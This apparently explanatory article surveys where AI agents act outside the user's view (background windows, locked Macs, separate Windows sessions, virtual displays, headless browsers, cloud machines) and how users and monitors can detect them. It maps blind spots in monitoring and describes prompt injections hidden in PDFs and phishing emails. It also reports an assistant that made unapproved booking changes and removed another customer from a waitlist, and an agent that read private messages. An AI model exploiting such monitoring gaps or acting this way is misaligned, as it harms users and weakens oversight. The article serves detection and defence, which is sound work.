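# Detecting AI agent actions performed outside the user's field of view

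## What it means for an agent to act out of sight

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, not only by answering in text. For example, an agent asked to file invoices opens the emails, saves the attachments and types the amounts into the accounting program, whereas a chatbot explains how to do it. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on text, which interprets the task and picks the next step. Other software connects the model to apps, files and memory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such systems as intended to run without continuous human intervention.

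An agent acts out of sight when the screen the user is looking at does not show the action as it happens. Users request much of this work and would rather not watch it, so the term implies nothing about the agent's motive. Detection means finding out that an agent is acting and what it did, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### The computer-use loop

In computer use, an agent operates ordinary apps by reading the screen or interface and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, sets out the steps. The user gives a task in plain language, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as a click at certain coordinates followed by a request for a screenshot. An application carries out the actions in order and returns the results to the model, which either requests more actions or ends with a written answer.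 This cycle repeats without any input from the user.

An agent can read and operate a computer without screenshots or clicks. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project to build openly available computer-use software, distinguishes four interfaces. The agent can look at pixels and click on them. It can use the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text in a window that screen readers for blind users also rely on. It can type commands into a command line, or it can call another service directly through an API, an interface meant for programs. An agent working through the accessibility tree can press a button without bringing the window to the front or moving the user's pointer.

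An agent can act on a computer without using the user's screen. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the interaction as a loop of two updates, in which the computer's next state depends on its present state and the agent's action, and the agent's next action depends on its context and the feedback it receives. That feedback may be a picture of a virtual display, which exists only in memory, or a few lines of text from a command. Neither update depends on what the user sees, so somebody has to add the user's view deliberately.

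### Process, window, session and virtual desktop

Suppose a user is writing a letter while an agent files invoices on the same computer. What the user could see of the filing depends on where the agent does it.

A process is a running program, such as a word processor or an accounting program. A process does not need a window. A script that renames invoice files and moves them into folders can start, do its work and exit without displaying anything on the screen.

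A window is the area where a process displays its contents and accepts clicks and typing. A background window is an open window in the user's own session that is covered, minimised or on another virtual desktop, such as the accounting program's window when it lies underneath the letter. The user can bring it to the front and may then see amounts appearing in it without anyone typing them.

Virtual desktops are groups of windows within one login session, and the screen shows only one group at a time. The user might keep the letter on one desktop and the accounts on another, and switch between them with a key press.

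A session is a whole logged-in working environment, with its own desktop, windows and input. Marcho's *Sessions, Desktops and Windows Stations* (2007) defines a Windows session as all the processes and other system objects that belong to one user's logon. A computer can run several sessions at once, and according to Microsoft's *Window Stations*, each has its own association with a keyboard, mouse and display. If the agent files invoices in a second session, the user cannot uncover its windows by moving their own aside. Small side effects may still reveal the session. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known issue in the preview of a Windows feature that runs agents this way, where a user shutting down the machine may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

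An agent working in a separate session may still act under the user's identity. The Windows feature gives each agent an agent account, an operating-system account distinct from the user's. *UFO2* (2025) describes a research system that also opens a second session, but the apps in it run with the user's own identity and credentials. The paper calls this session a virtual desktop, a looser use of the term. The difference in identity matters when someone later tries to establish whether the user or the agent performed an action.

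In Windows, "desktop" also means an internal surface that holds windows. Microsoft's *Desktops* explains that only one of the desktops available to the user is active at a time. Locking the computer switches the display from the desktop with the user's windows to a separate one for logging on. The letter and the accounts disappear from view, but both programs remain open.

### Three ways of not seeing

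An agent may act without the action being displayed to the user. For example, it might enter an invoice in a covered window or another session while the user works on a letter. The user could not notice this by paying closer attention to the letter, so they need a signal on the screen they are using or a record they can check afterwards.

A user may also miss an action that is displayed because they are looking elsewhere. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular users of generative AI about how they oversee it. One would give an agent a task, do other things and come back only to look over the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Showing every step would have made little difference to either of them at the time.

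Finally, the user may watch the action and not understand it. For example, the user may see a plausible amount entered in the accounts without realising that it belongs to a different supplier. In a controlled experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had participants complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling confident in their checking. Programming is a specialised task, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar weakness when people reviewed a computer-use agent's work. People reading a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors with real consequences. Simply showing users more detail may therefore not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, found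 that the reasoning an agent displayed helped only when people could keep up with it and understand it.

### The user and the monitor

The user sees the screen, any notices the agent or the operating system puts there, and the finished work. The user also knows what they meant by the request. Someone who has run a firm for years can glance at a list of payments and spot a supplier the firm has never dealt with.

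A monitor is a person or program, other than the agent and its user, that watches the agent's activity. It might be a company's security team or software that checks each action. A monitor doesn't have to rely on the screen. In the setup Anthropic describes, the model has no direct connection to the computer. An application receives each action the model requests, translates it into a real click or keystroke, and captures the result. That application is a natural place to keep a log because clicks in covered windows pass through it too.

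How much a monitor can detect out of the user's sight depends on how the agent works. Zhou and colleagues' software lets the model write short programs instead of making single clicks. One program can inspect several windows, choose its next step based on what it finds, and return only selected results to the model. A monitor that reads the exchange between model and application will have the program and its output, but not necessarily everything the program read. Full-screen screenshots leave out anything covered by another window, so a monitor that relies on them misses the same activity the user does.

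Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes other gaps in monitoring. Agents can work faster than human monitors can follow. They can start secondary tasks or further agents that operators do not always see, and the tools they use may run outside the monitored part of the system. The three ways a user can miss an action apply to monitors too, since a log can omit an action, go unread or mislead its reader. A monitor also usually has only the wording of the request from which to judge what the user wanted. A payment to a new supplier can look the same in a log whether the user wanted it or not, so the monitor may have to ask the user.

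### Why people want agents to work unseen

A computer ordinarily has one pointer, one keyboard and one window that receives typing. According to *UFO2*, computer-use agents often took over the mouse and keyboard for long periods, leaving the machine effectively unusable. If the user typed while an agent was filling in a form, the text might end up in the form. The user and the agent can work at the same time if the agent has its own session, or its own cursor, as in OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026).

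People also want to focus on other work while an agent runs. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, give the example of a writer who is working on a manuscript and wants a side task done, such as finding background music. They argue that the task should continue when its interface is closed, and that the user should be able to return, quickly see its state and go back to writing. In their prototype, each task shrinks to a small label at the edge of the workspace, which becomes half-transparent when nothing needs the user's attention.

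These aims conflict with detection. When Zhou and colleagues run an agent on a shared machine, their software first tries to act on interface elements directly, then to send input to one particular window. It takes over the foreground only as a last resort, after coordinating with the user. This order limits disruption to the user. But a pointer that moves by itself is also a fairly reliable sign that something is using the computer, and an agent working in the background doesn't move it. Designers then have to supply another sign that users will notice but that won't distract them from their work.

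### What can go wrong

An agent's actions can go wrong unnoticed even without an attacker. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking the result. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) notes that agents relying on vision alone can fail silently or only partly when the interface is in an unexpected state or something blocks the view. On a computer in use, windows open, close and move while the agent is choosing its next step, so coordinates that were right when it looked may be wrong when it clicks. For example, a dialog box that nobody noticed can prevent an invoice from being saved.

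An agent may also complete a task by doing something the user never approved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case, first reported by ABC News, in which a user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The agency classed this as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. Agents cannot always undo their actions, which is one reason to detect an action before it takes effect.

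OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading the model by placing malicious instructions in the material it reads, and compares it to phishing. The attack works because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text. Models can therefore mistake content for a command, and the problem may never go away entirely, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned, according to The Record. Companies train their models to resist these attacks and also scan incoming material for suspicious instructions, but Anthropic still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

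The planted text can itself be hidden from the user. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants a PDF of an algebra quiz with an extra problem that was invisible on the page but could be found by software extracting the text. Both assistants solved it. The extra problem was harmless, but it shows that a person and an agent can read different text in the same file. Criminals have tried this with email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found messages designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. An agent that files invoices opens this kind of email. If it was working in a background window and followed a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, the user would see neither the instruction nor the change.

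### The stages of detection

Detecting the altered bank account requires passing four stages in order, so the overall chance of detection is the product of the chances of passing each stage. A failure at any stage can leave the change undiscovered until the supplier complains about an unpaid bill.

1. The action leaves a trace. Here it might be the new account number, an entry in the accounting program's history or a line in the agent's own log. Other actions leave less behind, since merely reading a confidential file may change nothing in it. Traces can also disappear. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent with broad access that installs security updates and, because a malicious insider's request tells it to, deletes the firewall logs as well.

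2. Something shows or flags the trace. This may be an activity indicator (a sign on the screen while the agent works), a notice after the change or an alert from monitoring software. An entry in a history page that nobody opens gets no further.

3. Somebody notices. The user may be absorbed in the letter when the notice appears, and a member of the security team may have a long queue of other alerts.

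4. That person understands the trace and attributes it correctly. Attribution means establishing whether the user, an agent or another program caused the action. A user who sees the new account number might assume that a colleague entered it. If the agent worked in a browser where the user was already signed in, the website's records may not help, because, as OpenAI's *Computer Use* cautions, sites may treat the agent's clicks as coming from the user's account. Microsoft has made it a stated goal for Windows that an agent's actions be observable and distinguishable from the user's. Even then, knowing that the agent changed the number does not settle whether the user asked for the change, the agent made a mistake or an outsider planted the instruction. For that, an investigator needs the email the agent read, including the parts of it that no human reader would have seen.

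## Where agents work without appearing on the user's screen

Users often do not choose where an agent works. When someone delegates a task in Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app meant for longer jobs, Claude first looks for a connector, which lets it call a service such as Gmail or Slack directly. If no connector fits, it tries a web browser, and then it clicks and types in apps on the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives speed and reliability as the reasons for this order, since fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while clicking through Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often. The order also puts the least visible method first. If Claude collects invoices through the Gmail connector, no email window opens on the user's computer, and the user may see nothing until Claude reaches the accounting program.

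### Background windows in the user's own session

When an agent fills in the accounts in a window behind the user's letter, the user sees only the letter and has no particular reason to move it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has worked in the background on the Mac since April 2026. It can operate several apps at once, each with its own cursor, without bringing any of them to the front, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*. A user who finds one window the agent is using may therefore miss others. OpenAI has since turned the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, which contains Codex, ordinary chat and a section for delegated work, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

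Anthropic added background operation to its Mac app in early September 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. It is the default on macOS 15 or later. Claude usually leaves the user's pointer and keyboard alone. It may occasionally need the keyboard, but it generally waits if the user is typing. Some tasks also need the full screen. Anthropic says Claude asks permission the first time this happens in each session, meaning a stretch of work with Claude, not a login session. A user who agrees early in a long session may not be asked again before a later takeover. Users who would rather see everything can choose "Full control", which has Claude take over the screen while it works.

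An earlier Anthropic design instead lets the user follow every click but interrupts their work in other apps. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a version that runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands. When this version starts controlling the screen, it hides the user's other visible apps and leaves only the terminal and the apps the user has approved. The hidden apps return when Claude finishes its turn. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* still described this behaviour in October 2026. Only one Claude Code session can control the computer at a time, so the user also knows that no second session is clicking elsewhere.

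Whether an agent can work in a covered window depends more on the product than on the operating system. macOS, Windows and Linux all generally allow it, although some apps respond only when they are in front. Nous Research's *Computer Use* guide describes how the Hermes agent clicks, types, scrolls and drags in the background on all three. The user's pointer stays where it is, their typing still goes to their own window, and the screen does not switch to another virtual desktop. The larger companies' products do less on Windows. Claude's background mode works only on the Mac. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Codex took over the active desktop on Windows and could not work behind other windows.

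Background work sometimes becomes visible by accident. Anthropic gives the example of Claude clicking a link in an email app, which may open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use it. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. An unexpected web page could be the user's first sign that an agent is working in the email app.

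Monitoring software on the same computer can record more of an agent's work than the user sees on screen. OpenAI requires the Mac's Screen Recording permission so that Codex can see the app it is operating, and Codex can read that app while another window is in front. Monitoring software with the same permission could also capture the covered window, if it captures windows individually. The agent's own screenshots are a less complete source. Claude Code, for instance, leaves its terminal out of every screenshot so that Claude does not read its own output, which means an investigator working from those images would not see what the terminal displayed at the time.

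### A locked computer

On 21 May 2026, OpenAI announced that Codex could operate a Mac's apps with the screen off and locked, on instructions sent from a phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Users would ordinarily expect apps on a locked computer to sit idle. The user has to enable the feature in advance, and Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, which takes part in unlocking the Mac.

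OpenAI describes what happens when a task needs an app after the Mac has locked:

1. Codex checks that the attempt to unlock belongs to an active, trusted computer-use task. If it does not, Codex refuses and the user has to unlock the Mac by hand.
2. Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac, covers every display and blocks anyone at the machine from using it.
3. The agent operates the apps behind the cover.
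4. If someone presses a key or moves the pointer, Codex locks the Mac again. It cannot unlock the Mac automatically after that until the user has done so manually.

The desktop is therefore unlocked while the agent works, but a person standing in front of it sees a locked screen. In the image OpenAI published, that screen shows the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock. A passerby could tell that an agent was active but not which app it was using. The user, who may be away from the Mac, cannot see this screen and depends on what Codex sends to their phone.

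These safeguards mainly protect against a bystander using the unlocked desktop and against another program unlocking the Mac by the same route. They do little to help anyone follow the agent's work. OpenAI separately advises users to stay present while Codex changes account, security, network or payment settings, which they can't do if they have locked the Mac and left. Codex cannot approve security prompts or authenticate as an administrator, so it cannot make some of the most serious changes, whether or not anyone is present.

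After the Mac is locked, monitoring software that was already running can still record which programs are active and which files change. A capture of the full display may show only the cover, so the software would again have to capture the app's own window to show the agent's work.

Claude can keep working while the user is away, but only if the computer is awake and the Claude app is open. The Windows version of Codex that Vaughan describes works on the visible desktop while the user follows from a phone or another computer. Anyone in the room can watch that desktop, which is bad for privacy but means someone other than the user might notice a mistake.

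### A separate session on Windows

Microsoft has put some agents outside the user's session, in a contained environment called an agent workspace, where an agent has its own desktop and account. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) compares the workspace to "a separate desktop instance just for Copilot". Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that lets Microsoft's assistant Copilot carry out tasks on files and in apps, began to reach members of the Windows Insider testing programme in November 2025.

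In the first preview, the workspace ran in a separate Windows session. Microsoft chose this over a full virtual machine, which imitates a second computer, because a session uses fewer resources for common tasks and still keeps the agent apart from the user. The agent has only a limited view of what the user is doing, and the agent's windows do not appear on the user's screen unless the user asks to see them. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* reported that people can watch Copilot at work or minimise it and carry on.

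The agent's work can still affect the user's own files. With the feature on, an agent can ask for read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. If Copilot sorts a folder of invoices, the user will find them rearranged in the usual place. A later preview build let users decide for each agent whether to allow this access always, on request or never. The agent can also use any app available to all users of the computer.

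Windows leaves agent workspaces off by default, and only an administrator can turn them on. Turning them on enables them for every account on the device. On a shared family computer, one person may have done this without the others knowing the feature exists.

Microsoft lists three known issues that can reveal the workspace. Windows warns at shutdown that someone else is still using the PC, and it will not go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation. On some company computers, the agent's account also leaves behind a profile folder after the conversation closes, typically with a name ending in an underscore and a dollar sign. The folder is evidence that an agent had been there, but not of what it did. Microsoft is working on a fix for the leftover folders, so a monitoring system that relied on them could stop working.

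According to Microsoft, Windows runs connectors from its built-in registry in a separate session under an agent account by default. These connectors use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector that reads files or changes a setting may never open a window, so viewing the agent's desktop would not reveal its work.

Microsoft is now offering separate sessions to other companies' agents through Microsoft Execution Containers, software that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Microsoft said in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) that a container could keep an agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. The first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for a person to view and operate. The session option also required a test build of Windows at that time, according to Microsoft's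 developer page.

Execution Containers became generally available for Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. A report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *Microsoft позволит ИИ-агентам выполнять задачи параллельно с пользователем Windows* (2026), lists a separate session with its own account, desktop and clipboard among the isolation options. Some of these options may still be in preview.

When an agent runs in a separate session, Windows assigns it an identity and records the container's activity under it, so a list of running programs can show which ones belong to the agent. But a monitor needs access to that session to capture the agent's windows. Under Microsoft's design principles, administrators should have no special access to an agent that acts for somebody else, so a company's security team may have to rely on records of the agent's activity instead of looking at its desktop. Malware has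 long used hidden desktops to operate victims' programs, which gives security software a reason to check desktops other than the one on display.

### Virtual displays on phones

Google gives its Gemini assistant a virtual display so that the user can keep using the phone's physical screen while the agent works in an app, such as one for food delivery. The feature, which Google calls screen automation, opens the app in what Google describes as a secure, virtual window on the phone. The window has access to a limited set of apps but not to the rest of the device.

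Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how Gemini handles a request such as getting a ride to the airport. If Gemini can complete the task through a connected app, it does so without using the virtual display. Otherwise, it may ask for details and show a plan for the user to confirm before opening the app on the virtual display and tapping through it. The task continues if the user closes the chat. The user can open a live view at any point from the chat or a notification, and can stop the task or take control of it.

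Gemini may pause to ask the user for a password or payment details, and the user normally completes the final step, such as placing the order. Google warns that Gemini may still buy something without permission. If the user never places the order, the items Gemini added may stay in the cart, and they may be the only remaining sign of what the agent did.

As of June 2026, the feature was in beta for adults in the United States and South Korea and supported English and selected apps. It worked on the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Pixel 10 Pro XL and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, but not on Pixel phones in South Korea. Google (2026) planned to extend it to more users and manufacturers with Android 17.

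The virtual display is on the phone, but Google processes what happens on it in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. Google's servers therefore receive information about a screen the user may never open. A monitoring app on the phone would generally get less information, because Android doesn't let one app read another's screen without special access. It might detect that the delivery app was running and using the network, but not what Gemini had tapped.

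### Browser tabs and browsers without a window

An agent can work in a browser tab the user is not looking at. ChatGPT's desktop app can open a new tab in the user's regular Chrome browser and use sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Claude can also work in Chrome. If the browser window is visible, the user can see the new tab's title, which is easy to overlook when many tabs are open, but they see the page only when they select the tab.

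The ChatGPT and Claude apps also have built-in browsers. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the user can follow the page inside the app and add comments to it. The page is out of sight whenever another window covers the app. ChatGPT's browser does not use the user's Chrome profile and keeps a separate browsing history. If an agent used it to visit the user's bank's website, the visit would not appear in Chrome's history.

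Companies that monitor web use through a Chrome extension face a similar problem. OpenAI tells users to choose Chrome over the ChatGPT app's built-in browser when a task needs their Chrome extensions, so a monitoring extension would miss an agent that opened a site in the app. Software that watches the computer's network connections could still detect that something had contacted the site, though encryption would usually prevent it from reading the page.

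A browser can also run without a window, in what is called headless mode. Developers commonly use Chrome's headless mode to test websites, and an agent can start a headless browser with a typed command. The browser fetches the page, runs its code and can click its buttons, but draws nothing on the user's display, so the user can't find it by switching tabs or moving windows. It still appears in the computer's list of running programs, so a monitor can detect it and may be able to identify which program started it.

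### Shell commands and scheduled jobs

A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, such as one to rename every invoice in a folder. When no dedicated connector exists, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a shell called Bash for any job a command can do, and it controls the screen only as a last resort. The user may see the command and its output as text in the terminal, but one short command can change hundreds of files before the user finishes reading it.

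A scheduled job can run without even a terminal window. Windows, macOS and Linux can all start a program at a set time, even when nobody is at the computer, and a scheduler can start Claude Code in its non-interactive mode. Computer use does not work in that mode, so an agent running overnight could rename files and send data over the network but could not click through an accounting program. The user would find the results in the morning, and perhaps a record of the agent's actions if someone had set up logging.

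Users see less of an agent's off-screen work as it happens, but it can be easier to check afterwards than clicks in an app. Codex, for example, has a review pane that lists changes to a project's files. If the agent edits a spreadsheet with a command, the changed file can appear there straight away. OpenAI warns that changes made through desktop apps may not appear until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks them. If the agent clicks through an app's settings menu, the pane may never show the change.

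Commands are also easier to confine. As Vaughan points out, Codex runs them inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, whereas a click in a desktop app takes effect outside the sandbox. Microsoft's Execution Containers apply similar limits on Windows, and GitHub's command-line agent Copilot CLI already uses them. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) describes an agent that is updating a website and decides to change the server's configuration because that would be quicker. The container lets the agent read the configuration but blocks the change. None of this would appear on the user's screen unless the agent reported it.

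A monitor on the device can detect off-screen actions well, because an agent has to go through the operating system to start a program, change a file or open a network connection. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, when an agent runs in the user's session, Windows can tag the processes it starts, and Microsoft's security tools supply information about them. Without such a tag, a command from an agent can look much like one the user typed.

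### Cloud machines

The agent may not run on the user's device. ChatGPT has a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and, unlike the browser built into the desktop app, can continue a web task in the background after the user has turned to something else. OpenAI tells users of the desktop app to select "Work locally" when a task needs apps or files on their own computer. Requests typed into the same app can therefore be carried out on either OpenAI's computers or the user's, and the user may need to check a setting to know which.

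Microsoft sells a version for companies called Windows 365 for Agents. Each agent works on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer that runs in a data centre and that the company's administrators manage remotely. The main attraction is containment. Microsoft argues that if an attacker takes control of the agent, the damage should stay on a machine the company can discard. People also use Cloud PCs, and Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced new features for both in November.

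The user's own device shows almost nothing of this work. It may display progress messages in a chat window or a finished file, and it might be switched off while the agent is running. Monitoring software on the device can detect an encrypted connection to the provider, but not the agent's processes, windows or files, which are all on another machine. An employer therefore needs monitoring on the cloud machine itself, which Microsoft provides through a management service called Agent 365. A private user generally has to rely on whatever history the provider chooses to show.

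Connectors also let agents act without appearing on the user's screen, though on a smaller scale. When Claude sends an email through a connector, the email service sends it from its own servers, and the user's computer may not show it until the message appears in the sent folder. Isolating a cloud agent from the user's device does not protect the accounts the agent can use. For example, an agent on a Cloud PC can still pay the wrong supplier if it has access to the accounting website.

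### What remains visible in each place

The table applies when the user is doing something else and has not opened a live view, and when the monitor is software on the user's device with the permissions such tools normally need.

| Where the agent works | Example | What the user can see | What a monitor on the device can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background window | Codex and Claude on the Mac | The windows on top, and the agent's window if the user uncovers it | Running programs and file changes, plus the covered window if the monitor captures windows individually |
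| Locked computer | Codex on the Mac | A locked screen with a notice that Codex is using the Mac | Running programs and file changes; a full-screen capture may contain only the cover |
| Separate session | Windows agent workspace | Changed files and occasional side effects, such as a shutdown warning | Programs running under the agent account; the agent's desktop only with access to its session |
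| Virtual display on a phone | Gemini on Android | A notification, and later perhaps items in a cart | Possibly that the app is running and using the network, but not normally the virtual display |
| Background tab | ChatGPT or Claude in Chrome | The tab's title if the browser is visible | Sites visited, through a browser extension or other browser controls |
| Browser inside the agent's app | ChatGPT desktop app | The page, if nothing covers the app | Network connections, but nothing through an extension in the user's Chrome |
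| Browser without a window | Chrome in headless mode | Nothing | The browser process and its network connections |
| Shell command or scheduled job | Claude Code | Text in a terminal, if one is open, and changed files | Programs started, files changed and network connections |
| Cloud machine | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Windows 365 for Agents | Messages and results from the provider | A connection to the provider, but not the agent's actions |

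## Permissions to record the screen and control the computer

Before Codex can operate a covered window on a Mac, the user has to give it two macOS permissions. Capture permission lets an app read what is on the screen, and control permission lets it operate other apps. The user can check both in the Mac's settings, even long after the agent has finished.

A permission shows what an app can do, not what it is doing. An agent granted control permission in March may have used it every day since, or never. A permission prompt is more informative because it usually appears when a program has just tried to read the screen or operate another app. A user who gets one without having started anything has good reason to investigate. Once the user agrees, the program can usually do the same thing again without another prompt, so how much a permission system reveals about an agent's activity depends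 largely on how often it prompts the user.

Shell commands and connectors generally need neither permission, so an agent with no entry in these settings may still be working.

### How a Mac asks for and stores consent

The part of macOS that handles these requests is called Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. Control permission works roughly as follows:

1. An app tries to operate the Mac through its accessibility features.
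2. macOS displays an alert with two choices, to deny the request or to open System Settings. Opening the settings does not grant anything yet.
3. The user turns on a switch next to the app's name under Privacy & Security.
4. macOS stores the decision in a database and checks it whenever the app tries again.
5. The permission lasts until somebody turns it off. For some permissions, macOS also asks the user to renew it.

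Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, part of the Mac user guide, warns that an app with this access can also reach the user's contacts, calendar and other information. Someone who grants it so that an agent can fill in forms also lets the agent reach that information.

The stored list is useful evidence only if apps cannot change it themselves. An app with access to every file on the disk could previously alter the database that holds a user's privacy settings. macOS 27 moved that database to a protected location to prevent this, according to a post quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* on Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog.

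### Screen recording and the reminders in macOS Sequoia

The macOS system window picker lets a user share only a selected window or display with an app, without giving the app lasting access to the whole screen. This suits video calls, where the user knows in advance what to share. An agent may open several apps during a task, and nobody can select their windows beforehand, so the picker suits agents less well and they tend to ask for direct access to the screen.

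In macOS Sequoia, released in 2024, Apple began asking users to renew that direct access regularly. The prompt said the app was requesting to bypass the "system private window picker" and could record personal or sensitive information. It appeared weekly during testing, which testers disliked, and Apple made it monthly before the release, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly*. Apple also dropped a requirement to approve such apps again after each restart. Users could click "Allow For One Month" but could not allow an app permanently.

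Apple relaxed the reminders again in version 15.1. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* quotes the release notes, in which Apple said people would see fewer dialogs for apps they used regularly and whose risks they had already accepted. The prompt's wording remained a problem, and one reader asked what ordinary user would know what the "system private window picker" was.

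A monthly reminder might alert a user, within about a month, to a screen-recording program that someone else had installed on the Mac or that the user had forgotten. A weekly reminder would be quicker, but people who see the same prompt every week may stop reading it. The change in 15.1 makes the reminders least effective for the apps a person uses most. An agent that works every day may prompt fewer reminders than one the user tried once, even though it captures far more of the screen.

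### Managed Macs after macOS 27

Companies often manage their employees' Macs centrally. Until recently, an administrator could give an app permission to control the computer by sending the Mac a configuration profile (a file of settings). The employee saw no prompt, so they might never have learned that a program on their Mac could operate every other app.

Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, which describes the software before its release, announced the end of this method. Apple had discouraged it since macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27, which became available on 14 September 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *macOS 27 Golden Gate now available, here is everything new*). Administrators can now only suggest the permission. When the employee first opens the app, macOS shows a single prompt with the names of the company and the app, the company's reason, and "Allow" as the default button. If the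 employee chooses "Not Now", macOS asks about each permission separately. A company can bundle permissions such as Accessibility, the camera and the microphone in this prompt, but Apple's list does not include screen recording.

The new prompt helps employees find out what is on their Macs, but it can hinder monitoring, because security software often needs the same permissions as the agents it monitors. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a maker of security software objected that an employee could now decline a permission the software needs to work. Another developer's monitoring program used control permission only to read the front window's title. It ran as a background service with no interface, so there was no obvious moment for macOS to display the prompt. An Apple support engineer replied that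 the change was deliberate and that Apple wanted the user to be in control.

Reports in the same thread conflict on how completely macOS 27 closed the old route. One team tested a late beta and found that macOS accepted an old profile and displayed it as active, but silently ignored the control permission in it. A company checking its Macs would have believed that its security software was working. A second team found that an old profile did grant the permission on a freshly erased Mac. A third reported that its profile also worked, although the switch in System Settings at first appeared to be off. Apple was still fixing bugs in this area at the time, so the released version may behave differently.

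### Full Disk Access and device control in macOS 27.3

macOS 27 also replaced the familiar "Accessibility" heading in the privacy settings with a broader one, "Device Control and Data Access". Administrators first saw the new prompts in a test version in August 2026. One of them, dmccluskey (2026), in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, could find no way to manage them centrally. Apple's description of the setting in macOS 27.2, as Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, relays it, includes sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. A user who wants to know which apps can see the screen therefore has to check this setting as well as the one for screen recording.

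Full Disk Access, a separate permission, lets an app read files that macOS otherwise protects, such as stored emails, messages and browsing history. An agent with this access can read years of messages without opening the Messages app or changing any window on the screen.

In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant, arguing that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) links the decision to a report in *Inc.* that Meta's Muse agent had read a journalist's private messages, apparently without his permission. It was unclear how this had happened. Moren compares giving an agent this access to giving it power of attorney, because the agent can act for the user without their full knowledge, at least until afterwards.

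The new controls arrived in November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what a user has to do to give an app Full Disk Access:

1. Click the plus button in System Settings and find the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed an app automatically once it had tried to open a protected folder, but this no longer seems to happen. Apple has also removed the option of dragging the app's icon into the list.
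2. Choose how much to allow. The default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user picks.
3. To allow everything, click "Bypass System Protections" instead, and then click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which becomes available only after all of those confirmations, then enter a password and confirm once more.

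Afterwards, the "Files & Folders" settings permanently display an exclamation mark and a red stop sign next to the app, so somebody checking the Mac months later can quickly find the most powerful file permissions.

The beta also splits "Device Control and Data Access" in two. "Accessibility" is now meant only for assistive technology, such as screen readers. Agents and other automation tools come under a new setting, "System & App Protection Override", where the user can choose which apps a tool may control, such as Mail but not Messages. A tool allowed to bypass the protections entirely can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke, according to an Apple support article quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026). *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports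 that users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. This may be the most useful option for someone trying to follow an agent's work, because each request coincides with an attempt to do something. It would also interrupt the user constantly if the agent switched between apps often.

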